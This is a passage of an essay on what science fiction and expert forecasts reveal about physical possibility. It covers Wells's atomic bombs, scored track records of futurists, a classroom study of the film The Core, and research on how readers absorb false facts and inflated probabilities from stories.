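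Some of Wells's predictions look uncannily accurate. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a reactor in Idaho first generated electricity in 1951, close to Wells's date for atomic power. Wells also wrote that the old battlefields stayed sprinkled with radioactive matter.

But his bombs don't work like real ones. Each is a black sphere two feet across, made almost entirely of an artificial element called Carolinum. The airman bites a celluloid stud to let in air, which activates a coating that sets off the Carolinum from the surface inward. The bomb then keeps exploding, giving out half its energy in 17 days and half of the remainder in the next 17, while it melts into the ground and becomes a small volcano.

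A real fission bomb releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second. If Carolinum were as dense as bismuth, Wells's bomb would weigh about 1.2 tonnes, yet the airman lifts it over the side by hand. If it also held as much energy per kilogram as radium, it would give off about 8 billion watts once all of it was active, roughly the heat of three large nuclear reactors. At that rate, the bomb would take two hours to release as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. It would start terrible fires, but its blast could not flatten a city.

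Wells judged his own record modestly, writing in a 1921 preface that "the misses in the story far outnumber the hits". He was pleased with his guesses about how a European war would begin, several of which came true within six months of publication. But he had put the war off until 1956, partly because the plot needed time for his chemist to release atomic energy.

### What came from Frederick Soddy

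Wells dedicated the novel to a popular book on radium by Frederick Soddy, a chemist in Glasgow, and acknowledged that long passages of his story came from the book's eleventh chapter. Soddy had worked out with Ernest Rutherford that radioactive elements turn into other elements.

Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909) describes a bottle of uranium oxide, worth about £1, that holds as much energy as 900 tons of coal. In Wells's novel, Professor Rufus shows an Edinburgh audience a similar bottle at the same price, but puts its energy at 160 tons of coal. (The modern figure, for uranium that decays all the way to lead, is about 290 tons.) Soddy compared his generation to people who had seen wildfires but couldn't yet light a fire, and imagined a race with atomic power turning deserts and frozen poles into a Garden of Eden. Rufus makes the same comparison and imagines a similar transformation.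 Holsten's gold also has a precedent in Soddy, who remarked that if anyone broke a heavier element down into gold, the energy would be worth far more than the metal.

Soddy also imagined the danger, speculating that an ancient civilization might have mastered atomic energy and then ruined itself by a single mistake. Wells mostly added the human side of the story, including the war, the aircraft, the bombed capitals and the politics that followed.

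The enormous energy in atoms was already known when Wells wrote the novel. Soddy had kept half a grain of radium bromide for four years, during which it gave off nearly 300 times as much heat as the same weight of burning coal. The Spectator (1909) repeated his estimate that radium would eventually give out two million times as much energy as coal, so readers of book reviews could have known about it five years before the novel. The novel added no evidence of this energy, because Wells was repeating what he found in Soddy's book.

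Soddy admitted that scientists had no hint of how to begin releasing the energy quickly, and reported that heat, cold, pressure, chemicals and explosives had no effect on the rate at which radium decayed. He still hoped that someone would learn to speed up the decay, and Wells had Holsten discover how. Soddy and Wells were right about the stored energy but wrong about how it would be released. Fission is a different process, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in two and releases about four times as much energy as the nucleus would give off in its whole chain of natural decay.

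### "Deadline"

By 1944 a writer could get the method roughly right, because physicists had published it. Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* that March and described a bomb made with uranium-235, while the Manhattan Project was secretly building one. The University of Warwick's *Prescience, Prediction, Extrapolation and Inspiration*, by the astronomer Elizabeth Stanway, recounts that American wartime intelligence investigated the magazine. But its editor, John W. Campbell, had given Cartmill technical details from papers physicists had published before they stopped discussing fission openly in 1940.

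The details Cartmill had to invent were less accurate. In his bomb, powdered uranium oxide runs together in a cavity. Real bombs have to bring solid metal together very fast, or the chain reaction starts early and blows the material apart before much of it has split.

Writers who follow the science of their day also copy its mistakes. For an April Fools' paper, Stanway counted the constellations that pulp magazines gave as the homes of aliens. Over half of the references to Cygnus involved one double star, 61 Cygni, where astronomers had reported signs of a planet in 1942. Later data ruled the planet out. She concludes that science fiction extrapolates from current knowledge and has no special foresight.

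### What Szilard took from Wells

Szilard, who had devised a one-molecule version of Maxwell's demon, recalled in 1960 that he had read *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. It made a great impression on him, but he took it as fiction and didn't ask whether what it described could happen.

In September 1933 Szilard read in a newspaper that Rutherford had called talk of atomic power "moonshine". He was still thinking about this when he crossed a London street and realized that some element might absorb one neutron and give off two. Each split nucleus could then split two more. Eighty doublings would split about half a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb each doubling takes about a hundred-millionth of a second.

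Wells's novel gave Szilard a sense of the consequences of a chain reaction, but not the physics, since nobody knew about neutrons until 1932. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

Szilard couldn't learn from the novel which element would sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, because its published mass suggested that it could break up and release a neutron, but that calculation used a wrong value for the mass of helium. Indium failed too. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that it could drop the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann submitted their evidence that neutrons break up uranium. When Szilard heard of it in January, everything Wells had predicted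 suddenly seemed real to him, and he reinstated the patent.

Stanway points out that some predictions are self-fulfilling, as when engineers modelled folding mobile phones on the communicators in *Star Trek*. Such cases are a good reason to value science fiction, but they don't make stories better evidence of what is physically possible, because a story can influence what people try to build but not whether it will work.

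### Why one hit says so little

Most people who know about Wells's atomic bombs couldn't name a failed invention from the other novels of 1914. Isaac Asimov liked to tell a story about one of his own failed predictions. According to Big Issue, his short story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would ever climb the mountain, was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it.

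A made-up example shows why the forgotten stories matter. Suppose 300 novels each describe one future invention, and each invention has a 1% chance of coming true by luck. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If novelists had real foresight and were right 5% of the time, at least one hit would be practically certain. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so finding one hit among the 300 is almost no evidence of foresight. If someone had picked a single novel before knowing the outcome, a hit would have had a likelihood ratio of 5.

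The total number of hits is far more informative. Three hits among the 300 would favour luck over foresight by about 1,700 to 1, and fifteen would favour foresight by about 240,000 to 1.

Readers can also find more correct predictions by being flexible about what counts. The year 1933 in Wells's novel seems exactly right, but people would have been nearly as impressed by 1932 (the neutron), 1934 (artificial radioactivity), 1938 (fission) or 1942 (the first reactor). If Wells had picked a year at random from the fifty after 1914, he would have had a 10% chance of picking one of these five. Szilard himself remembered the novel as giving the right year for the discovery of artificial radioactivity, although Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced it in January 1934.

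### Counting the predictions

A full count for fiction would be very hard, because most stories don't say when their inventions will arrive, and those that haven't appeared yet may still do so. Nonfiction by the same writers is easier to score. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky describes a count he commissioned in 2022 while helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to check critics' claim that nobody could say anything useful about the long-run future, including the future of AI.

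He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are often called the "Big Three" of science fiction and became famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts. The consultancy Arb Research collected 475 files of their essays, books and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. It searched them with software and by hand for predictions involving technology, and contractors helped score these as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated how far each prediction went beyond what people already expected. Arb usually gave undated predictions the average time span of the author's dated ones.

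The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead, and the percentages exclude ambiguous ones. The "Technology alone" row covers claims about what machines would be able to do, and the row below it covers claims that also depended on the economy or culture.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Incorrect | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
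| Correct, all predictions | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Correct, technology alone | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Correct, technology with economy or culture | 32% | 40% | 19% |
| Correct, difficult predictions | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Together the three were right in 171 of 389 clear cases, or 44%. Counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers this to 37%, and counting them all as right raises it to 52%.

Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was a safe one, that nobody would have invented time travel.

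Karnofsky admits that there is no benchmark for deciding whether 44% is good. Someone who makes only safe predictions can easily do better, so the rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Arb tried to rate their difficulty, but its scorers knew what had happened since, which can make a bold prediction look obvious. Gavin Leech, who worked on the project, describes another effect of hindsight, saying he often smirked at an old claim and then realized that it had come true under a different name.

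### A harsher count

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much gloomier conclusion. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were old and clear enough to judge. Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. The predictions of others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score.

Luu then added some people he remembered as good forecasters, which he acknowledges introduced bias. The programmer Steve Yegge was right about half the time, and the economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, mostly because he made cautious predictions and bet against rash ones. Luu found that the better forecasters usually knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the worst applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. Both findings are plausible, but the first relies on the people he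 added from memory.

Kurzweil's supporters say that 86% of his predictions were right, counting those that were off by a year or two. Luu got his 7% by checking the list behind that claim. Karnofsky cites a 2013 project that scored a different set, Kurzweil's predictions about 2009, and found about as many true as false. These results differ so widely that the scorer's standards must matter at least as much as the forecaster's skill.

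Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* gives a rough idea of how much two scorers can disagree when they use nearly the same rules. Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model found ten of Arb's 14 predictions and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. It generally scored more harshly than Arb did.

The studies by Luu and Arb looked at different people, and they agree on more than their headlines suggest. Both found large differences between individuals. Karnofsky thinks past forecasters were overconfident, although Arb didn't measure this. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum post about Luu's essay, presents it as a rebuttal of Karnofsky and Arb, but neither study supports treating a famous futurist's word as strong evidence.

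### Possible, likely and soon

These scores measure whether something happened, often by a certain date, which is a much stricter test than whether it was possible. A correctly predicted invention must be physically possible, because it now exists, but a wrong prediction rarely proves that an invention is impossible. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and in 1960 he imagined fusion-powered factories extracting metals from seawater before the end of the century. Neither happened, though no law of nature forbids them.

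The rates in the table fit this distinction. All three writers did better at predicting what machines would be able to do than at making predictions that also involved the economy or culture, with combined rates of 51% and 35%. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly concludes that futurists are often too optimistic about timing and poor at judging which workable inventions will sell.

The share of the three writers' predicted inventions that are physically possible is therefore probably well above their hit rate. That inference doesn't extend to their fiction, where they could use faster-than-light travel whenever a plot needed it. Arb deliberately left the stories out, so its count is some evidence of how good three well-informed people's judgement was, but tells us almost nothing about their novels.

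### Experts who said it couldn't be done

Experts, like storytellers, have been wrong about what is possible. In *The World Set Free*, a schoolmaster assures his class that no man will ever fly. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb held nearly the same view in real life, and repeated his doubts in an article in October 1903, two months before the Wright brothers flew.

Newcomb reasoned correctly that if an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. He concluded that a machine big enough to carry a person would probably need some new metal or force. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can fly if it goes 1.4 times as fast. The Wrights needed a light enough engine, and hollow frames kept the weight down. A jumbo jet carries about a hundred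 times as much weight per square metre of wing as their aircraft did, mainly by flying much faster.

Maxwell's friend Peter Guthrie Tait made a similar mistake about the age of the Earth. Soddy quotes him telling geologists in 1876 that physics made it "utterly impossible" to allow them more than ten or fifteen million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Tait had reasoned that a hot Earth would cool in that time and that no known fuel could keep the Sun burning for long. He stated his premises, including that physicists knew all the laws at work. The law of conservation of energy still holds, but his list of energy sources was incomplete, since the Sun runs on nuclear fusion. He was also wrong about how heat moves inside the Earth, where slow currents of rock carry it outward.

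Rutherford's 1933 verdict, that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy in a commercially useful way, relied even less on a law. His colleagues could split lithium nuclei with fast protons, and each split released far more energy than the proton had brought. But at best about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, so the beam used millions of times more energy than the splits released. This showed that proton beams were a hopeless source of power, but Rutherford's verdict went further. The New York Review of Books recounts Szilard's objection that even Rutherford couldn't know what somebody else might invent.

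Rutherford judged the evidence he had correctly. Nobody in 1933 knew of an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard looked for one for five years without success. Even after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi's first response to Szilard's idea was "Nuts!" When Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that people may die of it. Fermi's estimate was still better than Rutherford's "ever", because it allowed for a method nobody had yet found.

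None of the three showed that what they dismissed would break a law of nature. They ruled out the methods they knew of and assumed there were no others, much as Smalley did when he took Drexler's lack of a working chemistry as a sign that assemblers couldn't work. When an expert calls something impossible, it helps to ask which law it would break. Heavier-than-air flight clearly broke none, since birds already flew.

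But these blunders were also selected for being memorable. People remember Newcomb and Rutherford because events contradicted them, and rarely collect the verdicts that held up. In 1775, for example, the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. Inventors have kept submitting such designs to patent offices, and none has worked in the 250 years since.

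## The Core: what audiences take from stories

Novelists, futurists and physicists have all been wrong about what is possible, and their mistakes matter more if audiences believe them. Few classroom studies have examined whether audiences do, and one of them used *The Core* (2003), a disaster film about the inside of the Earth.

In the film, the Earth's liquid outer core stops turning and the planet's magnetic field collapses. A geophysics professor, Dr Keyes, tells military leaders that the field has been blocking microwaves from the Sun, which will now burn everything. He demonstrates by scorching a peach with an aerosol can sprayed over a lit match. Later, microwaves destroy the Golden Gate Bridge while a crew drills down to the core to restart it with nuclear bombs.

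Textbook physics rules out the film's microwave threat. A magnetic field deflects moving electric charges, and microwaves carry no charge, so the Earth's field has never kept them out. They also make up only about a billionth of the energy in sunlight. The field does deflect charged particles from the Sun, but it became very weak during its last reversal, about 780,000 years ago, and life survived. The film also has the outer core stop turning. Spin can't disappear, so the rest of the planet would have to turn about 13% faster, and a day would last about 21 hours.

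### What the pupils believed

In *The Impact of Science Fiction Film on Student Understanding of Science*, Barnett, Wagner and colleagues (2006) followed 82 eighth-grade pupils in five classes taught by the same science teacher. The pupils spent four weeks on the solar system and four on the Earth. During the Earth weeks, they built a scale model of the planet's interior and compared it with a boiled egg. The teacher then showed *The Core* to three classes while the other two finished their portfolios. The pupils took the same 19-question test before and after the unit. Two weeks after the unit ended, the researchers interviewed 38 pupils and scored each answer from 0 to 4.

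The two groups started level and afterwards differed on only three test questions. The table lists those three, followed by the interview scores.

| Question | Saw the film | Did not | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: is the Earth's centre solid, liquid or gas? | 64% correct | 94% correct | Yes |
| Test: which picture shows the Earth cut in half? | 74% correct | 91% correct | No |
| Test: what causes the magnetic field? | 94% correct | 81% correct | No |
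| Interview: what does the inside look like? | 3.2 | 3.5 | No |
| Interview: what is each layer made of? | 2.9 | 3.4 | No |
| Interview: what is the magnetic field for? | 2.3 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Interview: what causes the magnetic field? | 3.9 | 3.0 | Yes |

The film group understood more about where Earth's magnetic field comes from but less about what it does, and the pupils got both explanations from Keyes. He correctly explains that liquid metal in the outer core produces the field, then wrongly claims that the field keeps out microwaves. When interviewers asked 22 film-watchers about the field's cause, 19 referred to the film. One girl had called the boiled egg her favourite activity, but in the interview she compared the Earth to a peach and mentioned diamonds, both from the film.

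One boy said he believed the claim about microwaves because Keyes "seemed to really know what he was talking about" and had been right about the inside of the Earth. This is a sensible way to judge a teacher, who has the same reason to be accurate about everything. It works badly for a film, because screenwriters can get the background right without hurting the story but have a reason to bend the facts the plot depends on. The film's accuracy about the Earth's layers is therefore hardly any evidence that its claim about microwaves is true.

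Some pupils did have doubts. One didn't think scientists could dig through rock that easily, because she would otherwise have heard about it on the news or from her teacher, which is a good argument about technical feasibility. She also remembered that auroras had something to do with the magnetic field, whereas in the film they came from static electricity, but she ended up unsure which was right.

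The study is small, and several things besides the film could have affected the results. Whole classes either saw the film or didn't, so the comparison is between three classes and two, but the significance tests seem to treat each pupil as a separate case. The classes without the film spent that time on their portfolios, which gave them extra revision. The teacher had also chosen the film, which may have made the pupils more inclined to trust it. Barnett and colleagues note that they interviewed the pupils soon after the film, when its influence may have been strongest. The answers about microwaves are still good evidence that the film had an effect, because the pupils named it as their source.

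### Learning false facts from fiction

Psychologists had already produced similar effects in the laboratory. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories containing true and false statements, then tested their general knowledge after a short delay. A false statement might be a character's remark that the Atlantic is the world's largest ocean. In three experiments, people answered questions with both true and false information from the stories, and did so more after reading the stories twice. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also became more confident that they had known the answers beforehand, even when the answers were errors that people hardly ever made without reading the stories.

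In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) found that warning readers that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on those errors any less. Simpler prose, which should have left readers more attention for checking, made no difference either. Having readers mark errors as they read reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it. Stopping at a particular claim to ask whether it is true seems to help more than a general suspicion of fiction.

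For *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) played stories to children in their first years of school. Children of every age learned true facts, but only the older ones later repeated the false ones. The older children were also better at remembering which facts came from the stories, so forgetting the source can't explain the errors. Someone can remember that an idea came from a film and still use it, as the pupils did with *The Core*.

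In *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, Fazio, Dolan and Marsh (2015) put the same kind of errors into either a coherent story or a list of sentences. Readers found the story more engaging but picked up more errors from the list. The researchers suggest that people who follow a plot attend to how events connect and don't take in stray details. Readers picked up more errors from the story when they had to fill in missing letters, which made them concentrate on individual words. Attending to the plot probably wouldn't have protected the pupils, because the microwaves in *The Core* are central to it.

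*Amazing Stories* (Horton, Rapp and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments in which people read true and false statements in either realistic or unrealistic stories. Readers used less of the misinformation from the unrealistic ones. If this holds generally, readers are less likely to pick up false claims from a story about dragons than from one set in a lecture hall. *The Core* has an outlandish plot, but its characters work in laboratories and universities and present its errors as lessons, so viewers may still absorb them.

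### Absorption and the label "fiction"

Many researchers explain these effects by transportation, the state of being absorbed in a story. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock developed a questionnaire to measure it and used it in four experiments, with stories such as one in which a psychiatric patient murders a little girl in a shopping mall. More absorbed readers held beliefs that fitted the story better and thought more highly of its main characters. In an experiment with 69 people, they also found fewer passages that struck them as wrong. In another, with 258 people, some readers were given instructions that made them less absorbed, and their beliefs changed less. This makes it more likely that absorption causes the change in belief, and isn't just a trait of people who are easily persuaded.

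Green and Brock found that it generally made no difference whether they labelled a story as fact or fiction. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) found no difference in how 1,742 online readers read a short story, whether they were told it was based on true or fictional events. But in a 1995 experiment by Deborah Prentice and Daniel Bailis, people who believed that a story was fiction accepted more of its false claims, such as that mental illness is contagious, than people who believed it was true. The safest conclusion is that labelling a story as fiction does little to protect readers from its false claims, and there is only thin evidence that the label makes readers more likely to accept them. Hartung's study is by far the largest of the three, but it measured how people read the story, not what they believed afterwards.

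### Detailed scenarios and imagined outcomes

People take false facts from stories, and also a sense of how likely events are. The best-known experiments on this second effect didn't involve fiction.

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, although the second scenario can't happen without the first. (These are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by large factors.) Of 245 students in Vancouver, those who estimated the probability of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere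 in North America gave an average of 2.2%. Those asked about a California earthquake causing such a flood gave 3.1%.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause has happened than how likely the two are together. A Soviet invasion of Poland would have made a break in relations quite likely, and this high probability raises people's estimate for the whole chain. To test the importance of the causal link, they asked students about Mr F., a man picked at random for a health survey. Asked which was more probable, 58% chose "one or more heart attacks and over 55" over "one or more heart attacks". When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Added details therefore seem to mislead people most when they explain one another, as they do in a good plot.

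The detailed estimate may still have been right. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and people who heard only about the break in relations may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of Poland. A scenario can correct that kind of oversight. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and even "establish the feasibility of outcomes", but they warn against using them as the main way of judging probability. A scenario can show that an outcome is physically possible only if every step in it is feasible. The microwaves in *The Core* would explain a burning bridge, but they couldn't happen.

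The political scientist Philip Tetlock later found something similar when he had political experts work through scenarios. They gave too many outcomes too high a probability, so the totals exceeded 100%, and the error was largest among the more open-minded experts.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a chain of causes leading to it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win–loss record. Some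 students also had to explain the imagined outcome, which didn't strengthen the effect. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it comes to mind easily. The similar win–loss predictions suggest that the influence is fairly weak when people have to give a figure.

Koehler gives a different explanation in a review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume that it is true and see how well it fits what they know. This changes what information they look for and how they weigh it, and they become more confident in it and less confident in the alternatives. This is awkward for the philosophers who discussed transparent iron, because Williamson's test of whether something is possible and van Inwagen's demand for a detailed description both begin with supposing it. If Koehler is right, such tests will tend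 to make people more confident in the scenario before they have found any evidence for it.

The usual remedy for this bias is to consider another outcome as well. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people became less biased when they also explained another plausible outcome of the same event, even if it wasn't the exact opposite of the first. For an imagined machine, the equivalent is to spend as much effort describing how it would fail as describing how it would work.

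Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues had students imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle pains, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely. This gives film an advantage over print, because special effects show viewers what they would otherwise have to imagine. The film scholar Stephen Prince, whose work Barnett and colleagues discuss, calls the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* perceptually realistic because they move, sound and catch the light as familiar animals do, although they refer to nothing real.

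### Likely, true or possible

Almost all these experiments measured whether people accept a statement or how probable they think an event is. Everybody already knew that Carter could win and that the Soviet Union could invade Poland, so the experiments provide little evidence about how stories affect people's judgement of what the laws of nature allow. An effect on one kind of judgement may not carry over to the other.

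*Fake science* (2018) is a rare exception. Observers watched a staged demonstration in which a performer seemed to work out which hand a person was holding a coin in, supposedly by reading tiny facial expressions and other psychological cues. The average observer was unsure beforehand whether such skills could work, and agreed more strongly afterwards that they could. Belief in the wider use of these skills to read thoughts also rose. In earlier experiments, a similar trick with a psychic explanation hadn't changed people's belief in the paranormal. A scientific-sounding explanation seems to persuade people where a supernatural one doesn't, which fits both the pupils' trust in Keyes and the finding that readers pick up less misinformation from unrealistic stories. However, a live trick is much stronger evidence than a story, since the observers saw something happen.

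In 2007 Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked 48 children aged four to eight and 16 adults whether extraordinary events could happen in real life. Some were impossible, such as eating lightning for dinner, and others were only improbable, such as finding an alligator under the bed. The children rejected the impossible events, as the adults did, but they often rejected the improbable ones too. Three further experiments that asked the question in other ways gave the same result for preschool children. Shtulman and Carey proposed that young children fail to imagine circumstances in which the event would occur, and take this failure as evidence that no such circumstances exist.

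Adults sometimes make the same mistake, as Simon Newcomb did about flying machines. Stories can help by supplying circumstances that people hadn't thought of. In a related 2019 experiment, Ori Friedman, Shtulman and Celina Bowman-Smith found that children were readier to accept extraordinary events set in a distant country. Moving a scenario to another planet may have the same effect on adults, though the laws of physics are the same there.

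Shtulman's and Koehler's results show opposite errors. People tend to reject an event too easily when they can't picture a way for it to happen, and to accept it too easily when they have just pictured one. Neither reaction depends on whether the event is physically possible.

### Do the details help or mislead?

Philosophers disagree about whether fiction's detail makes it a better or a worse tool than a short thought experiment. In *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) argue that it makes fiction better. They say that people seldom change natural laws in their everyday what-ifs, and hardly anyone wonders what would have happened if a plane had fallen upwards. Philosophers and novelists do change them, but philosophers describe the result in a few lines. People thinking about distant things concentrate on the essentials and ignore the context, and De Smedt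 and De Cruz think this makes short thought experiments fragile. As evidence they cite experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in which professional philosophers judged the same moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them. A novel restores the context and gets readers to care about the outcome.

In an episode of *Battlestar Galactica*, the leaders of a fleet destroy a ship with 1,345 passengers because it seems to be leading the enemy to the other 47,973 survivors. Philosophers often discuss the same kind of choice using a runaway trolley that will kill either one person or five. Few people feel much about the trolley, but the president in the series keeps a note of the ship's name on her desk.

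*Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* (Borstner and Todorović, 2025) replies to a stronger version of this view, defended by the philosopher Catherine Elgin. She holds that a thought experiment isolates a few features of a situation, as a laboratory experiment does, and that works of fiction are long thought experiments. Borstner and Todorović accept the comparison with the laboratory but say it counts against fiction, because novelists add the kinds of detail that experimenters remove to avoid disturbing the result. They argue that if even the order of the questions can shift philosophers' judgements, a novel full of sympathetic characters should shift them much more.

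Borstner and Todorović illustrate this with two works by Ursula K. Le Guin. *The Matter of Seggri* describes a planet with sixteen women for every man, where women keep men out of colleges, supposedly for the men's own good. Readers see at once that this is a bad excuse. In her satire on vegetarians, Le Guin argues that plants may suffer too, and describes people chewing them alive. Borstner and Todorović point out that farm animals eat plants, so people who wanted to spare plants would still do better to eat them directly instead of eating animals. Le Guin wrote both pieces skilfully, but only one supports a sound conclusion, so readers can't tell which argument to trust from how well it is written.

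The experiments support parts of both positions. Absorbed readers found fewer false notes in Green and Brock's study, which counts against the hope that absorption improves judgement. Borstner and Todorović rely on studies of false facts and expect richer stories to mislead more. But Fazio, Dolan and Marsh found that readers picked up less misinformation from an engaging story than from a dull list, and Horton and colleagues found that they picked up less from unrealistic stories than from realistic ones. These experiments also tested incidental facts, whereas the philosophers are arguing about a story's central idea. Nobody in this debate seems to have given readers the same imagined device as a novel, as a paragraph and as a set of figures, and compared how well they judged whether it could work.

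Some speculative novels show that a rich, consistent setting is little evidence of physical possibility. De Smedt and De Cruz mention Richard Garfinkle's *Celestial Matters* (1996), which works out in detail how people would travel through space if Aristotle's physics were true. The novel's universe is coherent, but measurements have ruled it out. Another of their examples, Hal Clement's *Mission of Gravity* (1954), keeps to known physics and is set on a flattened, fast-spinning planet where gravity is 3 times the Earth's at the equator and 700 times at the poles. Clement published his reasoning about the planet, treated finding mistakes as the reader's part in a game, and later conceded that his figure for the poles was far too high.

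Clement's planet shows that De Smedt and De Cruz are right about physical scenarios when readers check the details. The Ringworld's radius and spin, for example, gave such readers something definite to calculate. For readers who don't check, the same kind of detail only makes the picture more convincing.

Borstner and Todorović consider a compromise in which the reader extracts a thought experiment from the story and judges only that. They doubt it, partly because a reviewer objected that anyone who knows which details to keep must already know the moral of the story. The objection is serious for ethics but has less force in physics, where a reader can use a theory to tell which details matter. To check Keyes's claim, a reader needs to know only that the field is magnetic and the danger is microwaves. The reader can leave out the peach, the generals and the professor's job without knowing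 the answer in advance.

In *The Forever War*, Wiltsche (2019) suggests how fiction can be valuable without being evidence. His main example is Joe Haldeman's novel of the same name, in which soldiers travel so fast that centuries pass on Earth while they age by months. He compares it to Einstein's thought experiment about a moving train, in which someone beside the track sees flashes at both ends of the train at the same moment and a passenger does not. Wiltsche thinks the train helps people understand what relativity says about time, while the novel helps them understand what living with it would be like. Neither gives a reason to believe the theory, which rests on measurements, but a reader who already accepts it can learn from both.

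Some behavioural scientists now run experiments on imagined technologies. In *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon describe studies that place people in simulated futures and record what they do. One of their projects collected over 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. These experiments measure how people would react to a technology if it existed, though participants may predict their own reactions badly. Rahwan and colleagues use separate engineering evidence to judge whether the technology can exist. For driverless cars, they cite a 2007 prototype race and the permission for road tests that several American states had given by 2015.
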